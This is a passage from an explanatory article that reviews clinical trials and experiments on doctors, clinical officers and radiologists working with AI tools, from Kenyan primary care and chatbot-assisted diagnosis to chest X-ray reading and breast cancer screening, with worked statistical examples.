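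The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which patients had seen an officer with the tool.

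Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks, so 0.77 corresponds to about 23% fewer failures with the tool.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, which can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. Take two invented clinics, one of which has sicker patients:

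| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 6 of 600 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Both clinics | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failure is more common. An adjusted analysis compares patients mainly with others at the same clinic, which removes this distortion.

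The real trial was unbalanced in this way. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure whoever saw them, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was. Agweyu and colleagues don't report failure rates by clinic, so this explanation is likely but not established. Differences between individual officers, which the analysis also adjusts for, may have contributed.

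The adjusted ratio is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that the tool worked, because its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The results for the notes were much clearer. The panel reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher in the AI group for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time seen in the earlier study had almost disappeared. The model cost about four US cents per patient.

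### What officers did with red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases. The panel then judged whether each officer's response was clinically justified.

| Officer's response | Red alerts | Response judged justified |
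|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. In 487 of these, officers had followed only some of the advice, and in 214 they had rejected it outright. In the panel's view, the main problem was under-reliance, and officers usually made things worse when they departed from the tool's recommendations.

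That verdict may be too harsh on the officers, because the panel worked from the written record and couldn't see what the officers knew but hadn't written down, such as that a patient couldn't pay for a test. The tool also sometimes raises alerts even when the record explains the decision. One of Penda's clinicians complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Njeri found the advice helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong.

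Neither Kenyan study tested the AI deciding alone, so the studies can show augmentation but not synergy, and they don't justify leaving these cases to the AI. The tool also depends on the officer for its information. In the case of the baby with the heart defect, the software flagged a high heart rate, but Njeri had to listen to his chest.

### Why better notes may not have helped patients

The trial may have found no detectable change in patient outcomes because officers followed too little of the advice. In the 2025 study, treatment errors fell more during active deployment, but the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Officers in the control group may also have already benefited from the tool. The trial started four days after the previous study ended and assigned Penda's officers to new groups, so some of the controls had probably spent weeks learning from the alerts. Both problems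 would shrink any effect on patients, but they would also shrink the effect on the notes. Something else must explain why the notes' ratings rose without a detectable change in outcomes.

The notes may have improved more than the care did. AI Consult reads the notes and prompts officers for missing details, and in the trial they could copy its suggestions into the record. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the same kinds of errors as the physicians, it found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians found 13%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger effect may arise because an OpenAI model also assessed the notes as clinicians wrote them.

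*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined each patient and provided the treatment. The same physician later rated both plans without being told which was the revised one.

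The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported that the model helped them give better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians who had met the patients saw almost no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced this share by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans were less likely to leave out a needed medicine, but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

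For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written notes. They thought the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The treating physicians, rating the same plans, put the reduction at 4 points, with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. Abaluck and colleagues selected these patients because the treating physicians had given them especially poor or sharply changed ratings, so the size of the gap may not be typical. The academics could also be right, since much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics may have known more about the long-term risks.

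Laboratory tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes, provided little evidence that the model helped. After its feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more urinary infection and anaemia tests that did. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

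The Nigerian health workers had less training than Kenyan clinical officers, used a prototype and knew that their plans would not be carried out, so the results may not transfer to Penda. Still, they show that reviewers who see only the notes can find a substantial improvement where a doctor who has met the patient finds little. Some of the Kenyan trial's specific measures fit this pattern, with no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, or in how they managed high blood pressure or malnutrition, although some of these groups were small. But the tool did change more than the wording of the notes, because spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, several times the cost of running the model.

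The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from software that comments on notes. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, a standard approximation gives

patients needed ≈ 2 × 1.5 × 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 2 is for the two groups, and the 1.5 is the trial's own allowance for similarities between patients of the same officer. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Before any allowance for dropouts, the formula gives:

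| Treatment failure falls from 2% to | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 7,000 |
| 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| 1.75% | about 138,000 |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if treatment failures fell by the same proportion as treatment errors did in the 2025 study. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial's result is therefore compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or none.

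Finally, many of the errors may not affect whether a patient recovers within two weeks. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston notes that much of primary care deals with illnesses that get better by themselves. A child with a cold who gets an unnecessary antibiotic will usually recover anyway. In the 2025 study, raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only 2% of control patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if errors had caused all of those failures, more than 95% of errors would not have led to one within 14 days. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined errors and failures differently, but it suggests that the tool was unlikely to produce a large short-term benefit.

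Some benefits would also appear too late for the trial to count. Treating high blood pressure can prevent a stroke years later, and avoiding an unnecessary antibiotic helps limit resistance, which mostly benefits other people. Short-term measures can even make the wrong treatment look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients whose prescriptions included an inappropriate medicine later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

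## Doctors diagnosing with a chatbot

Penda's software comments on a plan the clinician has already written, but a doctor using a chatbot has to decide what to ask, when to ask it and what to do with the answer. Researchers have mostly tested doctors with chatbots on written cases. These can't show whether patients recover, but they let researchers test the AI alone on the same cases. In most of the newer trials, doctors did better with the AI than without it. When researchers also scored the AI alone, it usually did better than the doctors using it.

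### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, run in late 2023. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Half of the physicians had only their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, while the other half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

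For each case, the physician wrote three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 gave one point for each plausible diagnosis and up to two points for each of the other answers. A physician who got the most likely diagnosis right earned only two points for it, and could still score badly by leaving out the evidence against the alternatives.

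Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the score measures the quality of written reasoning, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. The results also don't rule out a useful benefit for the final diagnosis, where physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right (0.9 to 4.0).

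The physicians gained little from a tool that scored very well. The chat logs are evidence against low use as the explanation, since all 22 physicians in the GPT-4 group whose logs survived had used it. That doesn't show how much they relied on it in each case.

The physicians may also have prompted the chatbot poorly. They had no training in prompting, while the researchers refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone. If practice mattered, regular users should have gained more. Physicians who used ChatGPT more than once a month gained 5 points, while the rest lost half a point, but the confidence intervals (−7 to 16 and −8 to 7) are too wide to show whether practice helped.

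The physicians may also have discounted good answers that contradicted their first impressions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

The scoring may also explain part of the gap, because blank answers earned no points. A chatbot can fill in every box within seconds, while a physician who spends nine minutes on a case may not write out the evidence against a diagnosis they have already dismissed.

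GPT-4 helped more in a later trial by the same group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 physicians said what they would do for the patients in five cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without (2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of the gain may have come from the extra thinking time.

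Chatbots could help as much with diagnosis as with treatment. An effect of 6.5 points lies inside the first trial's confidence interval, so that trial, the smaller of the two, may have been too small to detect it.

### Who gives an opinion first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to remove the prompting problem. They reused the six cases and the scoring, and showed 70 physicians how to paste a whole case into a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other group answered first, then pasted their answers in with the case. The AI replied with its own analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's.

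| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

Both groups outscored the physicians without AI, which suggests that how physicians used the chatbot mattered in the earlier trial. The same people produced both the 75% and 82% scores, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

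The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that would affect a patient most directly. One would expect this when the AI is usually right, because a physician who has already committed to an answer benefits only by changing it. In the group that answered first, scores on these two parts rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

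Answering first also had a drawback, which the researchers noticed only when they read the transcripts. They had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but its analysis seemed to follow the physician's ideas anyway. If a doctor tells the AI that they suspect pneumonia and it ranks pneumonia higher as a result, the doctor may mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. Software could avoid this by sending the AI only the case and hiding its reply until the doctor has answered.

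The trial can't show whether it is safer for doctors to answer before or after seeing the AI's advice when that advice is badly wrong. A doctor who has answered first at least has an independent opinion to compare with the advice.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. Each worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got sound advice throughout, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

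If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points (14 × 6 ÷ 3). Because the researchers assigned the errors at random, the bad advice almost certainly caused the loss, and the course did not prevent it. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot with occasional errors is better or worse than no chatbot.

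In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that a model made by itself. They asked 46 physicians to answer multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions.

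The published counts show that physicians could have done better both at accepting the AI's correct answers and at rejecting its wrong ones. In 171 decisions, the AI was right and the physician was initially wrong, and physicians corrected their answer in 64% of them. In another 48, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, and physicians kept their answer in 65% of them.

| Rule for the final answer | Correct out of 736 |
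|---|---|
| Physician's first answer | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physician's answer after seeing the AI | 608 (82.6%) |
| Always the AI's answer | 644 (87.5%) |
| Whichever of the two was right | 692 (94.0%) |

The result in the last row couldn't be achieved in practice, because it requires knowing which answer is right. But it shows that the physicians knew some things the AI got wrong. They would have achieved synergy if they had been better at telling when to trust the AI.

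The passages were supposed to help with that. When the AI was right and the physician wrong, physicians corrected themselves in 77% of decisions if they thought a passage supported the AI, and 34% if they did not. But when the AI was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions if they thought a passage supported the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if they did not. Physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer.

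The findings on wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously. An experiment that varied the sources at random could separate this effect from the sources' own influence on physicians. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should show whether a source proves the answer or merely covers the same subject.

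### AI against doctors, and doctors with AI

Systems newer than GPT-4 have a much larger lead over doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

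Goh's physicians received a summary of each patient, but MAI-DxO had to gather its own information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier report on the project, explains that the simulation turns each published case into a series of steps. The doctor or AI chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. MAI-DxO makes these choices by simulating a panel of clinical experts. It updates its working hypotheses as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

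The physicians in the study worked alone, but a hospital would usually send the hardest cases to a specialist or a team, so the system's 83% to 36% lead is less relevant to hospital care than it looks. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and the system led on those too, by 33 points.

However, the study compares MAI-DxO with physicians and doesn't measure physicians using it, so it is relevant to replacing their decisions but provides little evidence about supporting them. The same is true of an April 2026 study in *Science*. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in that study, including on actual emergency department cases.

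By a rough calculation, physicians using MAI-DxO might diagnose about 66% of hard cases correctly. That is well above the 36% a typical physician managed alone, but 17 points below the AI's 83%. MAI-DxO must have been right where a typical physician was wrong in at least 47 of every 100 cases (83 − 36). The estimate assumes that physicians would accept the right answer in 64% of those cases, as they did in the skin disease study, and never switch to a wrong one. The acceptance rate could be quite different for another system, and only a trial with assisted physicians would show it. Microsoft's planned hospital study in Boston would not measure it, because it would compare MAI-DxO's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

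Three randomised trials published in 2026 do test physicians assisted by AI, though with other systems. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* used complex kidney cases and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the physician's top three. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* used the same measure, but physicians received the advice during a simulated consultation. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had physicians diagnose five rare-disease cases from their own specialty, using either internet search alone or internet search plus an AI called RaDaR.

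| Cases | Accuracy without the AI | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 37.2% | 57.5% |
| Simulated consultations (adjusted) | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Rare diseases | 28.0% | 49.4% |

These gains are much larger than those in Goh's diagnostic trial, probably in part because the models are better. The kidney trial's comparison group also had no other resources to consult, which makes any help look more valuable. The rare-disease result is stronger evidence that AI help works, because its comparison group could search the internet and both groups spent just under four minutes on a case. In the kidney trial, assisted physicians still scored about 20 points below GPT-5 alone, which scored 77.1%.

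The rare-disease trial also found a side effect. Among wrong diagnoses, physicians reported high confidence in 65.9% with RaDaR and 27.1% without it. Combining these shares with the error rates gives the number of confident mistakes:

| Per 100 cases | Internet search | Internet search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 72 | 51 |
| Wrong diagnoses held with high confidence | 20 | 33 |

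RaDaR prevented about 21 errors per 100 cases but left 13 more errors that the physician felt sure about. This could matter a great deal in a clinic, because an unsure doctor may order another test or ask a colleague, while a confident one may start treatment. The trial ended with the diagnosis, so it can't show whether the extra confidence would have harmed anyone. Chen, Zhou and colleagues treated this analysis as exploratory.

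### Keeping the skill to disagree

All these physicians had learned to diagnose without AI. Whether they would still be skilled enough to catch its errors after years of using it is a separate question. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. AI software can mark possible growths on the live video while the doctor searches. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

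Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). Afterwards, doctors there used it in some examinations but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the change. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

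The suspected cause is that doctors who get used to the software's markings search less carefully without them. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out in a reply published by the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient.

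The results with AI add to this doubt. After the change, the detection rate in examinations with the software was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% without it before the change, although that gap could be due to chance. Either the doctors' skills had fallen so far that the AI could not make up the loss, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the conditions for finding them had got worse. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, although a habit of attention might change faster than knowledge. Omer Ahmad took the finding more seriously in a commentary published with the study, and thought it should temper enthusiasm for adopting the technology quickly.

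Colonoscopy may also be a poor guide to diagnosis with a chatbot. Colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is still looking, so it can replace part of the search. But a doctor who must write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer still practises making one. This could be a reason to let the doctor go first even if seeing the AI first gives slightly better answers today, but nobody has shown that going first preserves skill. In Kenya, clinicians' first drafts seemed to improve while they had the tool.

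Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define what a better study would measure. Their "skilling effect" is

average result of doctors who have just lost the AI after using it − average result, at the same time, of doctors who never had it.

If higher results are better, a negative number means the doctors have lost skill. The Polish study had no group of doctors who never used the AI, so it could not separate lost skill from a change in patients or workload. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning doctors to always have the AI, never have it, or start or stop using it at different times. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt at all with how people's behaviour changes with continued use.

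## Radiologists and AI predictions

Doctors with a chatbot usually did better than doctors alone but worse than the chatbot. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, face an extra difficulty. The AI's prediction is often based on the same image they are reading, so it may add less information than it seems to. In a large experiment with chest X-rays, showing radiologists AI predictions did not make them more accurate on average. A hospital can use the predictions to decide how many radiologists, if any, read each scan, instead of showing them a prediction every time. In a Swedish breast screening trial that used AI partly to divide up the work, radiologists found more cancers with 44% less reading.

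### Chest X-rays with and without a prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray experiment with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients. In all four conditions, the radiologists saw the X-ray. Depending on the condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and did not receive the history. It gave a probability for each abnormality, such as a 40% chance of airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs that may be fluid, pus or blood.

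Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patient cases each, 15 under each condition, with the conditions in random order. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case so that they would forget it. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. These repeated readings let the researchers compare a radiologist's opinions of the same patient with and without the AI's prediction.

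Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the judgments of five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. An abnormality counted as present if the average probability they gave was above 50%. By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own opinions would have reached 0.88.

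Seeing the patient's history reduced the average gap between a radiologist's stated probability and the specialists' verdict by 4%, so it gave radiologists useful information that the AI lacked. The AI's predictions made no significant difference to accuracy, with or without the history. Readings took 2.8 minutes on average, and the predictions slowed them by about 4%.

Radiologists' probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see them. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when the AI was unsure. Seeing the predictions also made them less accurate in cases where they had been confident, on their own, that nothing was wrong. An uncertain prediction would not make someone less accurate on average if they combined all the information correctly, since they could give it little weight.

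### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues traced the losses to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinions (under-reliance). They also treated the AI's view as independent evidence, even though both views drew on the same image (*correlation neglect*).

In an invented example, 10% of patients who have a chest X-ray have a lung infection, so the odds of infection are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at the image. One patient's X-ray shows a faint shadow that is six times as common in infected patients as in others, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. But the patient has no cough or fever. Whatever the X-ray shows, the absence of both symptoms is only a sixth as common in infected patients as in others, so the odds fall back to 1 to 9. The radiologist correctly concludes that the chance of infection is 10%.

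The AI, which uses only the X-ray, now reports 40%. Its estimate is based on the same shadow and adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 10%. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will instead count the shadow twice, multiplying the odds by six again and arriving at 40%. Radiologists in the experiment typically acted as if missing an abnormality was twice as bad as a false alarm, which means ordering treatment or follow-up when the probability is above one third. The double counting would therefore lead the radiologist to order follow-up that the evidence doesn't justify.

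The researchers' model of how radiologists combine the two opinions is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who weighs the evidence correctly uses *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. In the example, the AI adds nothing, so the strength is 1 and its logarithm is 0. In the version that best fitted the data, radiologists ignored the overlap, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. With those weights, the radiologist in the example would report about 19%.

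Because radiologists give the AI's prediction little weight, counting the same evidence twice does less harm here, but they also benefit less when the AI has detected something they missed. Simply telling them to trust the AI more could backfire, because they would also give more weight to evidence they had already used.

To check this explanation, the researchers sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI as independent. The last column shows how much the error changed when radiologists saw the AI's prediction. Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, and it averaged about 22 points.

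| How a radiologist who double counts would change their opinion | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| In the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to an increase of about 0.2 points. The average effect is small because the gains and losses almost cancel out.

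In a replication, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Martin found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI, but more experienced radiologists did not reliably do so. In an interview with Krass, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring suggested, as another remedy, that developers could train an AI to focus on information people are not already using. Such an AI might score worse alone but help a radiologist more.

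*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking it carefully, and agreement rates alone can't show which. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no change in patient mortality.

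### The AI or the radiologist, but rarely both

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated whether each case should be decided by the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 per patient, treated the AI as free, and looked for the assignment with the lowest combined cost of time and errors.

The best way to assign cases to radiologists, AI or both depends on the cost of missing an abnormality. For airspace opacity, if a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If the cost is very high, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases and decide most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. The paper concludes that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

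When the AI predicted with high confidence that the lungs were clear, seeing the prediction made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When the prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI and were better off not seeing its prediction. Having a radiologist use the AI was therefore the best choice in few cases. If radiologists could learn to combine the prediction with their own reading correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI. Even then, and even if a miss cost $10,000, 21% of cases should be left to the AI alone, because the radiologist would reach the same decision.

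Hospitals should be cautious about adopting this division of labour directly. The calculation covers one abnormality at a time, but a patient whose lungs are clear may still have an enlarged heart, so someone might have to read the X-ray anyway. Radiologists may also read cases differently if they know they receive only the ones the AI is unsure about. The same researchers have developed a more general method for choosing which cases to automate and tested it on fact-checkers.

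### One reader or two

Breast screening is well suited to dividing work between AI and radiologists, because almost all mammograms (breast X-rays) are normal and many programmes have two radiologists read each one. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI, which gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, mammograms with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

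*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader. That is about 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or about 45% fewer. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the trial's measured reduction in readings at 44.2%, and reports that radiologists found 29% more cancers with the AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) without a significant increase in false positives.

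Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it prevents harm later. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, shown here with the detection rates from the review.

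| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, so the AI group passed narrowly. A difference this size could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.41), although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented it as an established reduction. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), a comparison that Gommers and colleagues treat as descriptive.

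The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Radiologists with the AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Two years of follow-up can't show how many belong to each group.

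MASAI also can't separate the effects of its two uses of AI. Removing the second reader from most scans saves time but wouldn't find more cancers by itself, so the extra detections probably came from the marks on the images or from closer attention to high-risk scans. AI-STREAM, a Korean study in the same review, supports the first explanation. Only one radiologist read each scan, and detection was 13.8% higher with AI marks, while the number of women recalled for more tests didn't change significantly.

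Showing radiologists what the AI has found can therefore help, even though it didn't on average with chest X-rays. One possible reason for the difference is that a mark on the image shows radiologists where to look again, while a probability alone, such as 40%, doesn't.

### A warning after the first reading

In Germany's PRAIM study, AI interrupted radiologists only when they seemed to have missed something. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either found something suspicious, they discussed the scan with a senior colleague and decided together whether to recall her.

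The software tagged the least suspicious scans, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologists' list. It also had a *safety net* for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read the scan without any marks from the AI. If they judged it normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change their decision or keep it. The software made no prediction for the scans in between, so radiologists never saw the kind of uncertain prediction that made decisions worse in the chest X-ray experiment.

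At least one of the two radiologists used the software for 260,739 women. The safety net led to the following results in this group.

| Step | Scans |
|---|---|
| AI considered the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed their decision | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

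Radiologists acted on nearly half of the alerts, even though about one in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, roughly the accuracy of the drug alerts in the invented hospital example. One likely reason is that the alerts were rare, appearing for fewer than 1 in 100 women. Of the 204 cancers, 142 were invasive and 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous.

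Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be a slight overstatement, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of the same scans. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologist rejected also had cancer.

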